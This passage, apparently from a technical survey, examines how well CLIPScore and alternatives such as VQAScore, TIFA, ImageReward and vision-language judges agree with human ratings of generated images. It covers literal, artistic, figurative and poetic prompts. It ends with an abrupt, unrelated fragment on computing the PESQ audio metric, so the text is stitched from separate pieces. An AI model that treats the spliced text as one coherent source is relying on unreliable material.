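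| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Choosing an image for a given caption is the task closest to judging generated images. Random scores would pick the right image for both captions 25% of the time. CLIP did so only 10.5% of the time, and never when the two photographs came from the same series. A model can fall that far below chance if one photograph often has the higher cosine with both captions, because the model then picks that photograph both times. A generator whose images had the same advantage would win a CLIPScore comparison without following its prompts any better.

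Winoground is small, and some of its examples also require common sense. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. In the part on attributes, a model has to prefer captions like "the crouched cat and the open door" to "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right 62% of the time, compared with 88% for BLIP, another model of images and text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues described such models as behaving like "bags of words", because they treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

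They also showed why training allows this. When they shuffled the words in two standard collections of captions and had CLIP and similar models match the captions to images again, most models lost little accuracy. CLIP is trained on this same matching task, so a model can do well in training without learning word order. As a remedy, they added harder alternatives to each batch, namely very similar images and copies of the right caption with the words rearranged. Further training on these batches clearly improved results on attributes, relations and word order.

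Later models built on this idea, but their test results can be misleading because some captions are easy to rule out without seeing the image. For example, "the horse is eating the grass" is a likelier caption than "the grass is eating the horse". *Flow-CLIP* (2026) replaced the test images with unrelated ones and found that models trained for such tests still partly favoured the original captions. Some of their accuracy therefore comes from recognising plausible sentences, which doesn't help when comparing images generated from the same prompt.

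Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's matching of attributes to objects without retraining its encoders. They multiplied its text embeddings by a single matrix trained on captions with swapped attributes. Changing the training objective alone is not enough. SigLIP replaces CLIP's competition between captions with a simpler loss, but *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) concluded that SigLIP's scores do not reliably follow how well an image matches a text. These improvements do not affect a CLIPScore calculated with one of OpenAI's original models, which remain the default in common software.

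Some researchers still use CLIP to judge which attribute belongs to which object, though it often gets this wrong. *Golden RPG* (2026) measures whether a generator gives objects the right attributes by checking whether CLIP rates each image as closer to its prompt than to a copy of the prompt with two attribute words swapped. If CLIP made this choice correctly 56% of the time, a generator that always got the attributes right would score 56%, and one that always swapped them would score 44%. Increasing the share of correct images from 60% to 80% would then raise the score by only 2.4 percentage points.

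### Agreement with people on eight kinds of prompt

Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve metrics on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++, a public collection of prompts, generated images and human ratings. The table gives Spearman's ρ between those ratings and six of the metrics. TIFA and VQAScore use a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image, while PickScore, HPS and ImageReward were trained on people's choices between images.

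| Prompts about | CLIPScore | TIFA | VQAScore | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | ImageReward |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | ImageReward |
| Position in 2D | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | VQAScore |
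| Position in 3D | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 | DSG, 0.43 |
| Actions | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.51 | HPS |
| Numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 | TIFA |
| Several of these at once | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | VQAScore |

CLIPScore was not the best metric in any of the eight categories. Its average correlation is 0.34, compared with 0.53 for VQAScore and 0.51 for ImageReward. If the categories are equal in size, each has 300 images and each category's correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

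CLIPScore did better on 2D positions than on colours, probably because of missing objects, even though CLIP can barely tell one spatial relation from its reverse. The images came from six older systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which often left out one of the objects in the prompt. People gave such images low ratings, and CLIPScore dropped too, but not because of the objects' positions. With newer generators that include both objects, its correlation with people's ratings could well be lower.

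### Dates, simplified sentences and culture

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tested prompts in which time affects how things should look, such as a one-month-old alpaca, the Berlin Wall in 1983 or a map of Europe in 1938. Two trained annotators labelled 500 images from five generators, recording whether the subject was present and whether its appearance fitted the time. They agreed closely on both. CLIPScore's correlation with their labels was 0.016 for the subject and −0.033 for the time, neither significantly different from zero.

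The result for time is easy to explain, because few captions on the web state an animal's age and few batches would contain two captions that differ only in a date. The result for the subject is more surprising, since CLIP is good at recognising objects. One reason may be that most images outside the artworks category showed the right subject, which leaves few failures to detect. Another may be that the correlation pools very different prompts. If maps generally have lower cosines than animals, that difference can hide the difference between right and wrong images of the same subject. But a metric that compares the prompt with a machine-written caption of the image reached a small but significant correlation of 0.157 on the same images, so the data don't fully explain the result.

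Souayed, Ebling and Gao (2025), in *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility*, used DALL·E 3 to illustrate sentences simplified for people with intellectual disabilities. Four accessibility experts made 976 assessments, which included a rating from 0 to 20 for how well the image matched the text. The correlation (r) between these ratings and CLIPScore was 0.13. Standardising each expert's ratings to adjust for differences in strictness raised r to 0.17, so CLIPScore accounted for about 3% of the variation in the standardised ratings.

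The experts agreed only weakly about the match (α = 0.38). If we treat α as the reliability of a single expert, the correlation can reach at most about 0.62, and CLIPScore's is far lower. The material was also hard to draw. Some sentences described memories or a person's career, and the average rating was only 5.5 out of 20.

The cultural study, *Exposing Blindspots*, tested five editing models by giving them the same kind of instruction five times in a row, such as to make a picture represent traditional clothing in Nigeria. Seventeen experts rated images of their own countries for quality and cultural accuracy, and the study averaged the two ratings. By the fifth edit, this average had fallen by 44.2%, while CLIPScore had risen by 0.7%. The correlation between the average rating and CLIPScore was 0.42. For Qwen-Image-Edit's images of Nigeria, CLIPScore rose by 5.1% while the experts' rating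 fell by 66.1%.

The editing models often used flags, colour schemes or generic props to represent a country instead of changing the details that its people would look for. These cues also help CLIP match a picture to a caption naming the country, so adding them could raise the score. But part of the fall in the ratings had little to do with culture, because repeated editing also damaged the images, and CLIPScore does not measure image quality. A metric of visual appeal that does not use the prompt had a correlation of 0.78 with the same ratings.

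### Why good generators get nearly the same score

Good generators differ mainly in details such as the number of cubes or which one is red. CLIPScore changes little with these details, so the scores stay close together even when people see large differences. After five edits, the average CLIPScores in *Exposing Blindspots* ranged from 1.86 to 2.06 across all models and countries, a difference of about 11%. Experts' ratings of the same groups of images ranged from 1.14 to 3.54.

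When scores are this close, chance can decide the ranking. Souayed and colleagues compared five ways of writing prompts, with 100 images for each, and the average cosines were 0.211, 0.210, 0.202, 0.201 and 0.199. If the cosines of single images have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two of these averages has a margin of error of about 0.008. That would be eight times the gap between first and second place, so another hundred sentences could easily have reversed the two.

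With 30,000 images for each system, the margin would shrink to about 0.0005, and a gap of 0.001 would be statistically significant. Such a small gap could still come from a constant bias, for example towards bright colours, and a different backbone might reverse the systems' order.

### Asking questions about the image

Question-answering metrics check the parts of a prompt separately. In *TIFA*, one such metric, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the share of correct answers. According to *DreamSync* (2023), the TIFA benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions.

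For the cubes and the sphere, the six questions might be whether there are cubes, how many there are, what colour they are, whether there is a sphere, what colour it is, and whether the cubes are to its left. If the vision-language model makes no mistakes, the images score as follows.

| Image | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As requested | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Three cubes | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
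| Cubes on the right | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Colours swapped | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| No sphere | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The score now falls for each of these errors, and the wrong answers show what the fault is. The size of the drop depends on how the language model divides the prompt into questions. A missing sphere makes three answers wrong here because three questions mention it. DSG, a later method, is designed to make each question cover a single, distinct fact.

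VQAScore asks just one question, in effect "Does this image show two red cubes to the left of a blue sphere?" The vision-language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of its answer, and the score is the probability of "yes":

VQAScore = P("yes" | image, question)

An image might score 0.90 if it matches the prompt and 0.55 if the colours are swapped. The vision-language model has an advantage over CLIPScore because it processes the image and text together, so it can check the word "red" against the cubes themselves. CLIP turns the image and text into separate vectors before comparing them.

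This helps most with colours and with prompts that combine several requirements. On the combined prompts in T2I-CompBench++, VQAScore reached 0.64 and CLIPScore 0.28. TIFA did well on colours and numbers but worse than CLIPScore on textures, actions and both kinds of position. Its score depends on every answer being right. If the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will answer all six questions about a perfect image correctly only 53% of the time.

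Question-answering scores also bunch together, but near the top of the scale. Kasaei and colleagues found many values close to 1, which makes it hard to tell a good image from a better one. In *TempViz*, Holtermann and colleagues generated at least seven questions per prompt and accepted an image if enough of the answers were correct. They scored this method by F1, which combines the share of accepted images that were right with the share of right images that were accepted. They averaged this with the same calculation for rejections. The result never exceeded 60% in any category, whatever share of correct answers they required, and for animals it never beat random labels.

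Other automatic checks rely on object detectors, and these can go out of date. *EPIC* (2026) re-examined 227 of its images that the detector-based benchmark GenEval had marked as wrong. The vision-language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. If GPT-5.5 was right, many of the images that GenEval now marks as wrong are correct. *SANEval* (2026) collected ratings of 500 images from four people who agreed closely with one another, and found practically no correlation between GenEval's scores and those ratings (r = −0.03). The paper's own metric reached 0.22, but this fell to 0.10 when the average human ratings were not rounded to whole numbers.

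### Learning from human preferences

PickScore, HPS and ImageReward start from a large set of human choices between images made from the same prompt. HPS and PickScore adjust CLIP itself to predict these choices, and ImageReward adds a scoring layer to a vision-language model and trains it on human rankings. In the usual set-up, the probability that people prefer image A to image B depends on the difference between their scores:

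P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the predicted probability that people choose A is 69%. Training raises A's score relative to B's if people chose A and lowers it if they chose B.

These choices include comparisons between generated images for the same prompt, which CLIP's original training lacked. ImageReward in particular benefits from them. Its scores matched human judgments better than CLIPScore's did in all eight categories of T2I-CompBench++, and it was the best metric for shape and texture. But PickScore, which was also trained on preferences, did worse than CLIPScore in every category except numbers.

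The weakness of training on human preferences is that a preference combines beauty, realism and the match with the prompt in one number, as *GenEval* (2023) points out. People may prefer a beautifully lit picture of three cubes to a dull one of two, even if the prompt asked for two, and a model trained on their choices will learn to do the same. In *CARINOX* (2025), Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues generated several images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest ImageReward score. Some of the images they kept still lacked an object that the prompt named, such as a blue mobile phone or a wooden knife.

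### Vision-language models as judges

Several papers from 2026 use a general vision-language model to judge the whole image and compare its verdicts with people's. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the model's ratings of relevance to the prompt correlated with human ratings at ρ = 0.70, about as closely as people's ratings correlated with each other. The model scored images with visible faults, like unreadable text, too highly. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash on 500 images. The human raters used the same checklist and scoring guide as the model, which probably raised the agreement. Agreement was weaker for prompts that required text inside the image.

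The choice of judge model makes a large difference. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), a study of how word order in a prompt affects an image's arrangement, tested four judges on 2,400 expert-labelled images. It measured their agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The best judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 0.81 and the worst 0.47. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, gave the same verdict on 70% of about 300,000 pairs.

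Judges do less well when the prompt requires knowledge about the subject. On the *TempViz* images, GPT-5 with three worked examples did best, with an F1 of 72%, compared with 48% for random labels. It made most of its mistakes on the ages of animals, which the human annotators found fairly easy.

Agreement between two judges does not show that either is right. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three models which of two images expressed a value more strongly. The models agreed with one another (κ = 0.55) much more than with the majority of people (0.12 to 0.30). Most of the difference came from ties, since people found the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs and the majority of the models did so in only five. Judging values is more subjective than judging whether a cube is red, but *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found a shared error on ordinary prompts too.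 It used one vision-language model to pick the best of 16 images and three others to judge the result. All three accepted many wrong images that the first model had picked, but rejected a much larger share of wrong images from another source. One of the three came from a different model family, so even a judge from another developer may not be an independent check.

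## Using CLIPScore on abstract, figurative and artistic images

Many prompts do more than list what a picture should show. Someone may ask for a line drawing that leaves most things out, a harbour in the Impressionist style, a loaf of bread "as hard as stone", or a picture that suggests old age. A program can calculate CLIPScore for all of these, but a correct match means something different for each.

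| Request | What a correct image shows |
|---|---|
| A sketch of a fish | A whole, recognisable fish in a few lines |
| A harbour in the Impressionist style | A harbour, with the brushwork and colours of Impressionism |
| Bread as hard as stone | Hard bread, and no stone |
| Old age | Anything that makes viewers think of old age, such as an hourglass |

Sketches and clip art are closest to images made from literal prompts, because the words still name what the picture should contain. Style is a property of the whole picture rather than an object in it. A simile names an object that the picture should not show, and an abstract idea like old age has no appearance of its own.

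### Clip art and sketches

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on Abstract-50S, a collection of clip-art scenes with captions. CLIPScore matched people's preferences between captions more often than a simple baseline did, but less often than metrics that use human captions as references. As in Pascal-50S, the judging method favoured those metrics. CLIP can evidently recognise simplified figures, but the test compared captions for the same picture, so it gives little evidence of whether CLIPScore can pick the better of two drawings.

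In *4-Doodle*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a system that turns text into a moving three-dimensional line drawing. They calculated the cosine similarity between the text and the drawing from four viewpoints, and their system averaged 0.314, just ahead of a rival called MVDream at 0.308. But they concluded that such scores are unreliable for sketches. In one of their examples, a drawing that showed only half of a fish's body scored 0.3000, while a more refined drawing of a fish scored 0.2847. This difference of 0.015 in favor of the worse drawing is more than twice their system's lead over MVDream.

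One likely explanation is that CLIP can already match an image of half a fish to a caption about a fish, so completing the body may not raise the cosine similarity. Sketches also leave things out on purpose, and CLIPScore can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a mistake.

A drawing of an eagle from the side had a cosine of 0.3053 with a text that described a front view and 0.2950 with one that correctly described a left view. This fits CLIP's weakness on spatial relations in literal prompts. In another example, the cosine rose from 0.3009 with 16 strokes, where the shape was unclear, to 0.3288 with 32, then fell to 0.3123 with 64. The fall may not be an error, since Chen and colleagues warn that too many strokes can make a sketch too complex. All of these examples are single drawings, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often.

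### Paintings in a named style

A painting can show the right subject in the wrong style. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* tested CLIP on subject and style separately, using museum works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington and AI-Pastiche, a set of 953 paintings in historical styles that 12 image generators made from 73 prompts.

CLIP identified subjects well, matching 87–90% of the AI-Pastiche images to the right prompt, depending on the backbone. This was easier than matching museum works to their descriptions, because there were few prompts and their subjects were quite different from one another.

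To test style recognition, the study compared each museum work with one text for each style in the collection, such as "an artwork in Baroque style". The best backbone, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ranked the correct style first for 45.7% of the works. ViT-B/32, the backbone in the original CLIPScore, ranked it first for 31.6%. About 1,260 of the works had a recorded style and 286 of those were Baroque, so always answering "Baroque" would have been correct for about 23%.

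CLIP often confused similar styles, such as Impressionism with Post-Impressionism and Baroque with Rococo, but the best backbone had the correct style among its first five answers 83.1% of the time. CLIP also tended to label works from several other styles "Academic". A backbone that is good at recognising subjects can still be poor at recognising styles. RN50x64, an older type of CLIP network, was the best at matching museum works to their descriptions (82.8%), but it recognised only 34.3% of the styles, slightly fewer than the smallest network of the same type.

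Style has little effect on the cosines. One Post-Impressionist painting had a cosine of 0.167 with the text for its own style and 0.171 with the text for the Academic style, so a difference of 0.004 decided the answer. Paintings with similar subjects also tended to lie close together in the embedding space even if their styles differed. This is probably because web captions seldom mention painting style. If the prompt asks for an Impressionist harbour, a sharp, photographic harbour may therefore score about as high as an Impressionist one.

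The best backbone recognised the requested style in 48.7% of the generated paintings, slightly above its rate on the museum works. This is odd, because the study found that the generators had not reproduced the historical styles convincingly. One possible reason is that many generators contain CLIP and may associate the same visual features with each style. If so, agreement between CLIP's classification and the prompt is poor evidence that an art historian would recognise the style.

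The study also used ratings from an earlier survey, in which people saw several images made from the same prompt and rated how well each followed it as good, neutral or bad. CLIP's cosines correlated with the average ratings at between 0.38 and 0.44 for all nine backbones, while one person's ratings correlated with another's at about 0.7. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the prompts were too long for CLIP and it received summaries of up to 300 characters, while people rated the images against the original prompts. Raters were also told to consider the subject, the style and the absence of visible faults, and CLIPScore was never meant to measure faults.

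In the study, a linear regression on CLIP's image embeddings explained almost none of the variation in people's ratings of defects, such as extra fingers and distorted bodies (R² close to 0). A more flexible model might find information that a linear one misses, but a cosine is an even simpler function of the embedding than a regression fitted to the ratings. Combining CLIP's cosine with the human defect ratings raised the best correlation with people's ratings of how well the images followed the prompt from 0.44 to 0.50. That is still well below 0.7, so defects account for only part of the disagreement.

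The rest includes errors unrelated to art. One prompt described two knights fighting on horseback, but the image showed only one knight. Another described a kneeling figure offering a white flower to a figure in blue, and one of the figures was missing. People marked both images down, but CLIP gave them high scores.

### Similes and metaphors

Figurative language causes problems even when CLIPScore is only used to choose between two captions for a photograph. Hessel and colleagues compared plain descriptions with captions written to be engaging. People preferred the engaging caption 65% of the time, while CLIPScore was higher for the literal one 80% of the time. If both figures refer to the same pairs, CLIPScore and people agreed on at most 55% of them, or on 41% if their choices were independent. But people were choosing the caption they liked better, while CLIPScore measures how well a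 caption matches the picture, so it may be right to score the literal caption higher.

In *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding*, Sahu, Ananthram and McKeown (2025) removed some of this ambiguity by checking that their figurative captions were accurate. They used language models to write captions for COCO photographs at five degrees of abstraction. For a photograph captioned "A small white sailboat in open water heading toward shore", a caption at the highest degree was "Freedom on the water: A sailboat glides through vast expanse." Human annotators found no errors or only minor ones in 92.4% of the captions at that degree.

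OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored the original caption higher than the most abstract one 80% of the time. It also scored the original above captions that named a wrong object, such as a bus instead of a car, at nearly the same rate. When Sahu and colleagues compared the most abstract captions directly with the wrong ones, OpenCLIP did no better than chance. So an abstract caption may score low because it is wrong about the picture, or only because it is abstract.

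Another of their tests is closer to judging image generators, because the text stayed the same and the images differed. It used metaphors such as "Thought is a vulture", each with two pictures from the image generator DALL·E 2, one that expressed the metaphor properly and one that was too literal. OpenCLIP scored the proper picture higher only 43% of the time. With about 1,540 metaphors, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points, so this is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

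Further training on the abstract captions helped somewhat. The best version chose the right picture 59% of the time, but it was the version for the least abstract captions, which suggests that the improvement did not come from learning about abstraction. In a separate test, OpenCLIP matched photographs to poems. The share of cases in which it ranked the correct photograph first rose from 15.1% to 16.2%.

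Similes show why the more literal picture gets the higher score. For the sentence "a man is eating bread as hard as stone", a generator might produce one image of a man struggling to bite into a dry, cracked loaf and another of a man with an ordinary loaf and a large stone on his plate. The word "stone" moves the text's embedding towards pictures of stones, and CLIP makes little use of the words "as hard as", from which a reader understands that no stone should appear. The cosines might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

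| Image | Cosine with the simile | Cosine with a literal version | People's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard loaf, no stone | 0.27 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary loaf and a stone | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.0 |

For the simile, the good image therefore has a CLIPScore of 0.675 and the bad one 0.75. The good image scores higher if the text is a literal version of the simile, such as "a man straining to bite into a hard, dry loaf", because this text names only things that belong in the picture.

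In *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They collected 1,576 similes, each comparing something to one of 80 everyday objects, and gave them to five image generators. Three annotators then gave 500 of the images two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how clearly the literal object appeared and one for how well the image reflected the meaning of the whole sentence.

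CLIPScore had a correlation (r) of 0.38 with the presence of the unwanted object and −0.04 with how well the image matched the meaning. With 500 images, the margin of error is about 0.09, so the correlation with meaning is indistinguishable from zero. PickScore did no better, with 0.34 and −0.03. The annotators' ratings of meaning had a correlation of −0.60 with the presence of the literal object, so disagreement among annotators cannot explain the near-zero correlations.

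That correlation of −0.60 raises a question. If CLIPScore rises when the literal object appears, and people then think the image matches the sentence less well, CLIPScore should have a clearly negative correlation with their ratings of meaning. If this were the only link between the two, the correlation would be about 0.38 × (−0.60) = −0.23. It is actually close to zero, so something else in CLIPScore must be working in the opposite direction. One can estimate how much with a partial correlation, which removes the influence of the literal object:

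[−0.043 − 0.382 × (−0.601)] / √[(1 − 0.382²)(1 − 0.601²)] ≈ 0.25

Among images where the literal object is equally visible, CLIPScore would therefore have a weak positive correlation of about 0.25 with people's ratings of meaning, probably because the score still depends on whether the image shows the rest of the sentence, such as the man and the bread. In the raw score, this useful information and the error caused by the literal object roughly cancel out.

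The averages for the five generators show how this affects a ranking. Wang and colleagues used YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in images, to check whether the literal object appeared.

| Generator | Images with the literal object | CLIPScore | Match with the meaning, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 34.9% | 29.03 | 3.48 |
| Dreamlike | 29.8% | 30.12 | 3.45 |
| PixArt | 49.5% | 30.59 | 3.21 |
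| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 32.5% | 29.45 | 3.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 61.4% | 30.17 | 2.85 |

People rated FLUX.1 highest, but it has the lowest CLIPScore. Qwen-Image has the second-highest CLIPScore, although people rated it last. The rank correlation (ρ) between the human ratings and CLIPScore is −0.5, but five generators are too few to establish a general pattern, and the ratings cover only 100 of the similes.

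A follow-up experiment is stronger evidence. Whenever YOLO found the literal object, Wang and colleagues regenerated the image with a different random seed, up to five times, and kept the first version without the object. For Qwen-Image, this reduced the share of images with the object from 61.4% to 24.4%, but CLIPScore also fell, from 30.17 to 29.36. CLIPScore fell for all five generators, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected this fix.

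The detector itself predicted people's ratings much better. Its results had a correlation of 0.83 with ratings of the literal object and −0.51 with ratings of meaning. But it recognises only 80 kinds of object, which don't include stones. An image without the object can also fail to convey the simile's meaning, for example by showing soft, fresh bread.

Pictures designed as metaphors do not always leave out the literal object. In *Blending Concepts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 visual metaphors from advertisements and illustrations. In some, the two things being compared appear side by side, like a cigarette whose shadow is shaped like a handgun. In others, they merge into one object, or one is absent and the viewer has to infer it. A high CLIPScore could at best suggest that both things are present, which is right for the cigarette and the handgun but wrong for a metaphor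 that should leave one of them out.

The benchmark therefore has a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about which two things an image combines, how it combines them, what it means, and which part of one thing corresponds to which part of the other. Five people answered the same questions for 200 images, and the model agreed with them about 80% of the time, by a measure that gives common and rare answers equal weight. Agreement was 88% on which things were present but only 71% on how the image combined them. The image generators also struggled to combine things correctly. When a metaphor required one thing to be absent, only 18.9% of their images were judged to have the right structure.

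### Poems

A poem usually names some objects and leaves much of its meaning unsaid. For *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four image generators illustrate 320 classical Chinese poems. One poem mentions the moon, the mountain passes and soldiers who have not come home, but it is about the misery of an endless war. An attractive moonlit landscape can match the words without conveying any of that misery.

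People rated the 1,280 images on ten dimensions, including technical quality, cultural accuracy, the poem's central imagery and its emotion. The quality score, which is the average of all ten, had a correlation (ρ) of 0.14 with CLIPScore. All four generators scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on the question-answering metric VQAScore, although their quality scores from people ranged from 72.5 out of 100 for Midjourney V7 to 91.1 for Google's Nano Banana Pro.

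The figure of 0.14 has two weaknesses as evidence against CLIPScore. Much of the quality score reflects things like technical quality and the absence of garbled writing, which have little to do with how well an image matches a text. Hu and colleagues also do not report whether CLIPScore received the Chinese poem, a translation or the whole prompt, which matters because the original CLIP works mainly in English.

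Ranking only the four images for the same poem is a fairer comparison because it removes differences between poems. On this test, CLIPScore reached a Kendall's τ of 0.21, which means it ordered about 60% of the pairs as people did. VQAScore takes more compute but did worse, with a τ of 0.03, or barely more than half of the pairs. Neither metric was good enough to choose an illustration.

Both metrics seem to miss a common failure, in which an image doesn't convey the emotion its poem calls for. In about 15% of the ratings for images where the poem called for an emotion, annotators found none, often because the generator had drawn the figure from behind or too far away to show a readable face. An illustration of a lonely traveller mooring a boat at night got full marks for depicting the scene but only 0.33 out of 1 for emotion. Because the picture contains what the poem describes, a metric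 that checks for those things is unlikely to give it a lower score for weak emotion.

Hu and colleagues built their own evaluator from a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. It receives the image, the poem and a rubric that explains each mark. For emotion, an image gets 1 if it fully matches the poem, 0.67 if it roughly does, 0.33 if it shows no emotion where the poem calls for one, and 0 if it shows a conflicting one. They first trained the model to reproduce people's marks, then used reinforcement learning to reward closer agreement. They tested it on poems they had kept out of training.

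| Evaluator | τ for images of the same poem | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.03 | 52% |
| Same model and rubric, without the training | 0.17 | 59% |
| CLIPScore | 0.21 | 60% |
| Trained evaluator | 0.43 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet with the rubric | 0.44 | 72% |

With the rubric alone, the small model ranked images no better than CLIPScore. Beating CLIPScore required either training on human marks or a stronger model. The trained evaluator did about as well (τ = 0.44) when some of the images came from a generator not in its training data. But it still orders more than a quarter of the pairs opposite to the human marks, and emotion remains the hardest dimension for it.

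The average mark can also hide the most important failure. An image with full marks on eight dimensions, 0.33 for emotion and 0.5 for overall impression still averages 0.88. People's overall impression correlated much more strongly with the central imagery (ρ = 0.67) and the emotion (0.58) than with artistic style (0.28), so anyone using such a rubric should look at the separate marks.

### Ideas and moods

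Some older results are more favourable to CLIP. In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) ran an online game in which players wrote prompts to try to reproduce a target image. Scores based on CLIP embeddings agreed moderately with people's judgments of how similar the images were. But these scores compared two images, which avoids the difficult step in CLIPScore of comparing an image with a text.

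Wang, Chan and Loy (2023), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, did compare images with texts. Their method, CLIP-IQA, uses two opposite descriptions, such as "happy photo" and "sad photo", and converts the difference between their cosines into a probability:

P(happy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 × (cos_happy − cos_sad)))

If an image's cosines with the two opposite prompts are 0.225 and 0.215, its CLIP-IQA score for the first prompt is 0.73. When people picked the happier or the more peaceful of two photographs, CLIP-IQA's scores matched their choices about 80% of the time, and the match was similarly good for a few other pairs of opposites.

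The second description probably explains much of this success. If bright colours raise an image's cosine similarity with every text, its CLIPScore for "happy photo" goes up, but its CLIP-IQA result does not change because the increase cancels out. However, the method needs a clear opposite, which many ideas lack. It is also easier to tell happy from sad than loneliness from grief, and an illustrator may care about the second distinction.

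In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, Ghosh, Liu and Jiang (2026) studied images that suggest an idea through associated things, like a canvas and brushes for an artist. A language model listed suitable objects and then described a scene without naming the idea, and an image generator drew the scene. Human annotators judged that 84.3% of a sample of 1,000 images suggested the idea without showing it directly. When the generator received only the word for the idea, the figure was 41.2%.

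Most of these images had cosine similarities between 0.20 and 0.25 with the word for the idea, with a peak around 0.225. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of success because they think an image that showed the idea directly would score close to 0.30 and an unrelated one would score much lower, so a middling score suggests an indirect connection.

The scores do not support this reading well, because other kinds of image can score the same. In Lightning AI's example, even random noise had a cosine of 0.244, which is inside the range that is supposed to indicate a meaningful connection. That example used a different text and possibly a different backbone, but we still cannot assume that unrelated images score far below 0.20.

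The text is also a single word, usually an abstract one, because Ghosh and colleagues left out concrete words like "table". Photographs with full captions typically score near 0.30, and even the most direct picture of "justice" might score lower. A middling score could therefore be due to the kind of text rather than the kind of image.

A better test would score three images against the same word: one that shows the idea directly, one that suggests it, and one made for a different idea. If the suggestive image usually scored between the other two, a middling score would be some evidence that an image suggests its word. Ghosh and colleagues report no such comparison with their CLIP scores, which add little to the evidence from annotators that the images work.

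Their dataset also includes a more direct test, in which viewers see an image without its prompt and choose what it suggests. For example, one image shows an elderly man and a child inside an hourglass, and the possible answers are recuperation, contentment, age and disability. People chose the intended answer for 86.9% of the images and the best vision-language model for 65.9%. Guessing would give 25%. If used to judge images, such a model would therefore reject many that people understand.

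An image can be easy to match to its poem and still be a poor illustration of it. Hu and colleagues asked people to pick the right poem for each image from four candidates, and the participants' success had a correlation of only 0.23 with the image's quality score. The generator Seedream made the images that were easiest to match but came third on quality, apparently because it illustrated the poems very literally.

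### Where CLIPScore remains usable

CLIPScore is still useful for some parts of these tasks, provided that the text it receives describes something that should be visible.

| Kind of image | What CLIPScore can do | What needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art and sketches | Find drawings of the wrong subject | Completeness, viewpoint and the quality of the drawing |
| Paintings in a named style | Check the main subject | Style, missing figures and visible faults |
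| Similes, metaphors and poems | Compare images with a literal description of the intended scene | Unwanted literal objects, meaning and emotion |
| Ideas and moods | Compare two opposite moods, in the way CLIP-IQA does | Whether viewers recognise the idea, and whether the image is any good |

For figurative prompts, someone should write the literal description before seeing the images and use the same one for every generator. Otherwise, they may describe the scene that a favourite system drew. A simile or metaphor can have several good illustrations. "Bread as hard as stone" could show a man straining to bite a loaf or a loaf that has broken a knife, and a description of the man would unfairly lower the score of the image with the knife. CLIPScore can help find images that don't match the description, but a person should look at them before rejecting them.

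## Computing PESQ and reporting which version was used

PESQ first compensates for differences between the original and processed recordings that telephone listeners barely notice, such as a constant delay. It then estimates how loud each recording sounds at every moment and frequency, and reduces the remaining differences to one number. The standard went through several versions between 2001 and 2018, and different software packages can give very different PESQ values for the same pair of recordings.

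ITU-T published the method as a written description and a program in the language C. Where the two conflict, the program takes precedence.

### Level, filtering and timing

The program first scales both recordings to the same fixed power, measured between about 350 and 3,250 Hz, because PESQ assumes that listeners hear every recording at the same comfortable volume. That volume is 79 dB SPL at the ear (decibels of sound pressure level, where 0 is roughly the faintest audible tone). With this scaling, halving a recording's volume leaves its score almost unchanged, which systems trained on PESQ can exploit.

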